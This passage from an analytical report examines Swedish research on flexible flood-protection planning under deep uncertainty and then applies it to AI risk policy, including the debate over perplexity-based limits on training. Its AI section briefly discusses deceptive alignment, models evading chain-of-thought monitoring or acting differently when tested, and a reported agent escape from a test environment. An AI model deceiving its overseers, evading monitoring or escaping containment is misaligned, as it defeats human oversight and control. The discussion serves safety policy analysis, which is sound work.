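Participants valued working with colleagues from other departments and said they felt more confident about handling uncertainty, but the researchers did not evaluate these opinions systematically. Every group came up with measures for problems it had not known about. The workshops alone took 90 to 144 hours of staff time in each municipality, and the researchers did much of the preparation. Several participants doubted they could find the money, people or expertise to work this way routinely.

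Carstens and colleagues were surprised that learning about uncertainty made the officials want larger static margins. The officials saw no way to enforce future measures through a plan, and they had little experience of flexible methods. The researchers could not tell which reason mattered more. Geography may also have contributed, because the land in these municipalities is rising by 65 to 75 centimetres a century. That would roughly cancel the researchers' lowest scenario, a global sea-level rise of half a metre by 2100. Building high enough from the start is therefore easier there than in southern Sweden, where the land rises more slowly.

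### Four obstacles

In their 2021 final report on the programme, Wikman-Svahn and Carlsson Kanyama name four obstacles to robust methods in Sweden.

One factor is how experts communicate uncertainty. Decision-makers often want to be told "where the line is", and consultants have a reason to give them a single figure. If every national authority uses one metre as its highest value, a municipality that wants to plan for two has to justify going beyond official advice. The authors compare this with research on emergency planning, where uncertainty can cause discomfort and lead people to pass difficult judgements to someone who seems more competent.

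Planning law is another obstacle to flexible flood protection. A detailed development plan, the binding plan for a small area, must make land suitable for building now. It cannot require a municipality to build an embankment later, when the sea reaches a certain level. Officials at Boverket, the national housing and planning agency, told the researchers that a municipality could already postpone some protection if it controlled the land and had made a clear political commitment. It was unclear whether the county administrative boards, which review the plans, would agree.

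A municipality may also lose track of a postponed measure as staff leave, priorities shift and agencies merge, or it may run out of money. One Boverket official feared that worsening conditions would strain all of society so much that it could not afford the wall it had been counting on.

The last obstacle is municipal resources and attitudes. Planning for a range takes more work than planning for one level, and small municipalities would probably need consultants. The programme's researchers also found that local politicians were less concerned about climate change than their officials, which made it harder for the officials to ask for resources.

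### The flexibility gamble

Metzger and colleagues, again including Wikman-Svahn, turned the worry about changing organisations into a general argument:

1. A flexible plan works only if someone monitors conditions and acts at the trigger points, perhaps for many decades.
2. Monitoring and acting for so long requires organisations that keep their responsibilities, funding and attention.
3. Public organisations in Sweden are not stable enough for anyone to rely on this, although Sweden is among the best-governed countries in the world.
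4. Flexible plans may therefore be less robust than they look, and the problem is probably worse in most other countries.

The authors are concerned about making flexible plans routine, because hundreds of small plans would compete for the attention of the same few officials. They accept that a government might keep watch over one nationally important project, though they think even this is risky. A participant in one of their workshops said that municipal planning is meant to "close cases", while flexible plans keep them open.

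*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant et al., 2024) provides a way to test these premises. It reviews 238 papers on adaptive pathways, the family of flexible methods behind the Swedish workshops. Marjolijn Haasnoot helped develop these methods, so she and her colleagues have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

They agree that flexible plans need monitoring and find that such monitoring is still at an early stage. Only 18 papers identified indicators to watch, and 13 set values that would trigger action, typically for use in computer models. But monitoring need not be constant. New York and the Netherlands planned to reassess their measures every six years. One national agency could also measure sea level for every municipality, although someone would still have to connect its measurements to each local plan. The first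 premise therefore holds, but the burden of monitoring may be lighter than Metzger and colleagues suggest.

On the second premise, Haasnoot and colleagues list long-term funding, supportive laws and clear responsibilities among the conditions for success. The Dutch programme has long-term funding and a legal basis, which suggests that a duty can outlast the people who first held it. Their review also describes a flood scheme on New Zealand's Hutt River, where residents wanted the largest measure immediately because the money was available and they feared, like the Boverket official, that it might not be later.

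The review also reports that few flexible plans anywhere have been fully implemented, because of rigid planning rules, reluctance to create uncertainty for developers, pressure for quick profits and short political cycles. These obstacles can stop a plan before monitoring begins, so the finding is weaker support for the gamble than it seems and does not show that organisations abandon monitoring once it is under way.

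For the third premise, Metzger and colleagues cite decades of administrative reform and a national survey in which three-quarters of municipalities lacked the resources to supervise the built environment as the law requires. One civil servant told them, "The Transport Administration may not exist in 30 years". They have no example of a Swedish town that missed a trigger point, and they acknowledge that their answer is partly speculative because flexible plans are new.

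A government-appointed inquiry has since provided good evidence of a similar failure by Swedish municipalities, which do not readily reopen old decisions. Klimatanpassningsutredningen's *Bättre förutsättningar för klimatanpassning* (2025) explains that municipal plans from as far back as the 1800s still give permission to build, and that municipalities almost never amend plans just to keep them up to date. In some of the areas these plans cover, nobody has ever assessed the flood or landslide risk.

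The argument is weaker when extended from Sweden to other countries. Metzger and colleagues rely on a World Bank ranking of government effectiveness, but an effective government may still reorganise its agencies often. The Netherlands, with its long history of water management, might be a better test of whether any country can sustain flexible plans. The Dutch, London and New York programmes show that monitoring can begin and continue for some years, but they are too recent to show that it can last for fifty.

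The conclusion also depends on a comparison with static protection, which needs organisations too, because someone has to maintain a sea wall. An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of missing a trigger point. A town can build a full wall now for 60 million, or a low wall for 20 million and raise it later for 50 million. The chance that the sea reaches the trigger point is 40 per cent, and if nobody acts, flooding costs 300 million. If m is the chance that the town fails to act, and future costs count as much as present ones, the expected cost of the flexible plan is:

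20 + 0.4 × [(1 − m) × 50 + m × 300] = 40 + 100m

The flexible plan is cheaper than the full wall if m is below 20 per cent. If the chance of reaching the trigger point is 60 per cent, m has to be below about 7 per cent. Metzger and colleagues give good reasons to think m is not negligible, but they do not estimate it. Their argument therefore shows that planners should not assume flexible plans are more robust, but it does not show how often static plans are better.

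### A web tool and five interviews

The workshops needed too much time and expertise, so some of the researchers turned the method into a web tool that municipalities could run largely by themselves. Carlsson Kanyama, Zapico and colleagues, including Wikman-Svahn, tested it in five coastal municipalities in 2022 and interviewed one official from each in January 2023 (*The Greatest Benefit Is to Think Differently*, 2024).

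All five officials found the tool easy to use. Like the earlier participants, they valued working across departments. One official entered about 130 vulnerable objects and areas into the tool. The officials' main complaint was that it left out flooding from heavy rain, which some of them already faced.

They were more optimistic about flexible measures than the professionals Metzger and colleagues had met. Two thought their municipalities could manage such measures by recording them in formal plans. A third agreed "to a certain extent", citing a low wall designed to be raised later. A fourth was doubtful because the municipality often investigated the same question twice within a few years. The fifth had not dared to show local politicians the highest sea-level scenarios because the national weather agency, SMHI, had not yet published suitable material on them.

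The interviews show that officials can use the method with little help, but they are very weak evidence of how many municipalities could carry out a flexible plan. Even if five randomly chosen officials had all agreed, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at least about 55 per cent of municipalities shared their view. The researchers recruited the municipalities through existing contacts and each municipality chose its own interviewee, so the sample was not random. The interviewers also belonged to the team that had built the tool. The officials were predicting what their municipalities would do, and none had yet had to act on a trigger point.

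### Has Swedish law changed?

In 2018 Sweden adopted a national adaptation strategy that included flexibility among its principles, and began to require municipalities to describe climate risks in their comprehensive plans. These plans guide development but are not binding. The rules for detailed plans still made it difficult to postpone measures.

The 2025 inquiry proposed eleven changes to existing law, most of which would take effect on 1 January 2027. One would let municipalities reserve land in a detailed plan for future flood protection, so that houses aren't built where a wall may be needed. Another would give them more power to make a building permit conditional on protective works. That power would help with measures needed before people move in, but less with a wall that may be needed in fifty years. Municipalities would also have to amend or repeal plans that allow building on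 empty plots where the risks are too great. None of the eleven changes would introduce trigger points into detailed plans, although the duty to amend or repeal risky plans would make municipalities review some old decisions.

The inquiry also proposed that the state take responsibility for building sea defences along certain stretches of coast. This could address the flexibility gamble better than the changes to planning law, because a national body could monitor many places and would not depend on a small municipality's budget. SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, agreed in its response, *Bättre förutsättningar för klimatanpassning* (2025), that the state should take more responsibility for flooding from the sea.

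According to Fastighetstidningen's *Regeringen smiter undan notan* (2026), the government had still not presented a bill by June 2026. This made the inquiry's starting date hard to meet. Work on related rules continued, and in August the government invited comments on SMHI's review of the ordinance on national agencies' adaptation work (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av SMHI:s rapport Översyn av förordningen om myndigheters klimatanpassningsarbete*, 2026). In November it invited comments on a proposed EU regulation on climate resilience.

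Sweden Green Building Council's *Från sårbarhet till motståndskraft* (2026) argues that much of what needs to be done does not require new legislation. The inquiry itself argued that national guidelines would reduce the uncertainty that holds municipalities back. Such guidelines could make flexible solutions easier to defend if they gave a range of sea levels and explained when to review a plan. If they gave a single figure, municipalities would be building to a new fixed level with the same weakness as the old one.

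## How far the approach carries over to risks from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) also involves deep uncertainty, because experts disagree about how capable it will become, how likely a catastrophe is and how much freedom to give up to prevent one. Wikman-Svahn's publication list at KTH contains no paper on AI risk. The nearest entries are two papers that Carlsen led and Wikman-Svahn co-wrote, one from 2010 on assessing technological change that disrupts society and one from 2014 that uses scenarios in which technology and society develop together to imagine robots for civil protection. Any comparison with AI therefore has to draw on other authors. The parallels with flood planning are this report's inferences, and neither Wikman-Svahn nor those authors have drawn them.

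### Policy with and without a probability of catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people who work on AI safety rely heavily on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The case for using such estimates is strongest when the possible loss is extreme. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 1 trillion is an expected loss of 10 billion, which would justify a good deal of prevention. A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend, and its budget will make sense only for some probabilities.

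The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses a commentator who accepts that AI has so far affected the economy like an ordinary technology. He still thinks its risks are different because new abilities emerge unexpectedly, and that this justifies restricting what companies release. The essay replies that governments can make society more resilient without such restrictions, although they have so far been reluctant to invest in this.

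Narayanan and Kapoor object that probability estimates for an AI catastrophe have no good basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of such a catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure.

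They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, which is close to what climate planners call a robust solution. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe two sides that disagree fundamentally about the long term but substantially agree on near-term policy. However, the two sides also share near-term forecasts, including that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. If progress is faster than they expect, their agreement on policy may weaken too.

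No-regret measures also fail to settle the hardest choices. Releasing powerful models openly would help defenders if AI is an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open release cautiously and to be ready to change course. This policy would not be acceptable in every future, so although they avoid stating a probability, their advice seems to depend on a rough judgement that the dangerous futures are unlikely. Indeed, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

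The port study suggests a compromise, which is to calculate the break-even probability first and ask about likelihood afterwards. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing 1 trillion. It pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent. Forecasters who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent can then agree to adopt the safeguard, though one who puts it at 0.01 per cent will not. The calculation is useful only if everyone accepts that the safeguard reduces the risk, and people disagree about whether limiting who may have powerful AI would do so.

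### Asking where the safeguards fail

Lempert, who helped develop Robust Decision Making, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when uncertainty is deep. He is writing about policy in general, but his point fits the AI debate, where Narayanan and Kapoor see two entrenched camps and think evidence is unlikely to resolve their differences.

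A few papers, including *Rebooting AI Governance*, have proposed using deep-uncertainty methods for AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that perform well in almost all of them, instead of preparing for the two or three most likely. This would be harder than it was at the port, where analysts could fit a curve to a long record of past sea levels. A simulation of AI policy would need equations for how companies, governments and AI systems affect one another, and experts would disagree about those as well.

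Bottom-up analysis can also be done without a simulation. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. A bottom-up analyst would ask what abilities a model would need for this monitoring to miss a dangerous action, and how close present models are to having them, whereas a forecaster might ask when AI will become dangerous. Developers can at least investigate the analyst's questions by experiment.

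The results would be less reliable than the measured height of a quay, because a model may behave well in tests and badly once it has more power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. Those outside defences resemble the barriers Wikman-Svahn recommends, and they too help only if they are independent. People who expect a superintelligence think it could easily defeat any attempt to detect its aims.

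### Perplexity as a trigger point

In AI policy, the counterpart of a trigger point is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated capability, its developer must have a stated safeguard in place before going further. People with different forecasts can accept the same commitment, because those who think the capability will never arrive also expect the commitment to require little of them.

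In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something of this kind for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the model's average loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model divides text into, and N is the number of tokens. P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely candidates for each token.

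In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He expects the main current methods of checking models to become less effective. He proposes that developers not cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

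Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A flood plan with the same gaps would have no usable trigger point.

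Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. The most important is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

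The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

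Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be even smaller, because a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

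Kaplan thinks this shift of effort would be dangerous in itself, because he considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

His remaining objection is that companies could game the measure by changing their training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. They could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice this trick, but in subtler cases it might be hard even to define gaming.

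Honest companies can also get misleading scores. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

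These objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity as the only trigger, but they have less force if it is used alongside other measures, because a company would then have to game several at once. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, and had himself named progress outside pretraining as a problem.

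Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty with AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments largely assumed more capable AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Flood planners have an easier task because a tide gauge measures the water level itself, and a street floods at the same level whether melting ice or warmer water raised the sea. Perplexity is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity score.

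### When the danger grows faster than the response

AI may leave much less time than the sea does between a trigger point and the danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a safeguard takes a year to develop and this trend continues, time horizons will grow about tenfold in the meantime:

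2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A developer would have to start work on a safeguard when models were at a tenth of the level that made it necessary. The six years between reviews in the New York and Dutch flood plans would span 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase.

The pace of AI progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A trigger point based on the earlier pace would have left too little time to act.

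The tests used to measure AI models also need frequent replacement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added harder ones. Measuring the sea doesn't change it, but AI models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when this is happening.

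Delaying AI could also lead to faster progress later, whereas a town that postpones building does not make the sea rise faster. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies that agree to a limit on AI may go on discovering better methods without yet using them. If a company then breaks the limit, or the industry relaxes it, capability could jump back towards its earlier trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and the industry could improve it later.

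Robustness is little help with futures that are catastrophic under every option. Suppose that two policies both end in catastrophe if someone builds a certain kind of AI. Comparing their worst cases cannot separate them, and counting the futures in which each is acceptable separates them only by how well they do in other futures. This could be a serious mistake if one policy made it less likely that anyone would build the system. AI policy can affect which systems companies build, whereas a town's choice of sea wall does not affect the height of the sea. Decision-makers therefore need to judge at least which policy makes the catastrophe less likely. If that policy does worse in the other futures, they also need to judge how much less likely it makes the catastrophe, which again requires the disputed probabilities.

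The speed of AI is nevertheless a reason to prepare responses in advance. If developers had already built and tested a safeguard and needed only a month to deploy it, time horizons would grow by only about 21 per cent before it was in place. The trigger could then be set at about four fifths of the dangerous level instead of a tenth, which would cause fewer false alarms. Preparation is also useful to people who distrust forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects they cannot foresee.

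The short timescale also reduces one part of the flexibility gamble, since an organisation is less likely to forget a commitment within two years than within fifty. Competition may be a greater threat to AI commitments. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If this account is right, a company can stop quickly even without an agreed trigger point, but it has less reason to stop if its rivals carry on.
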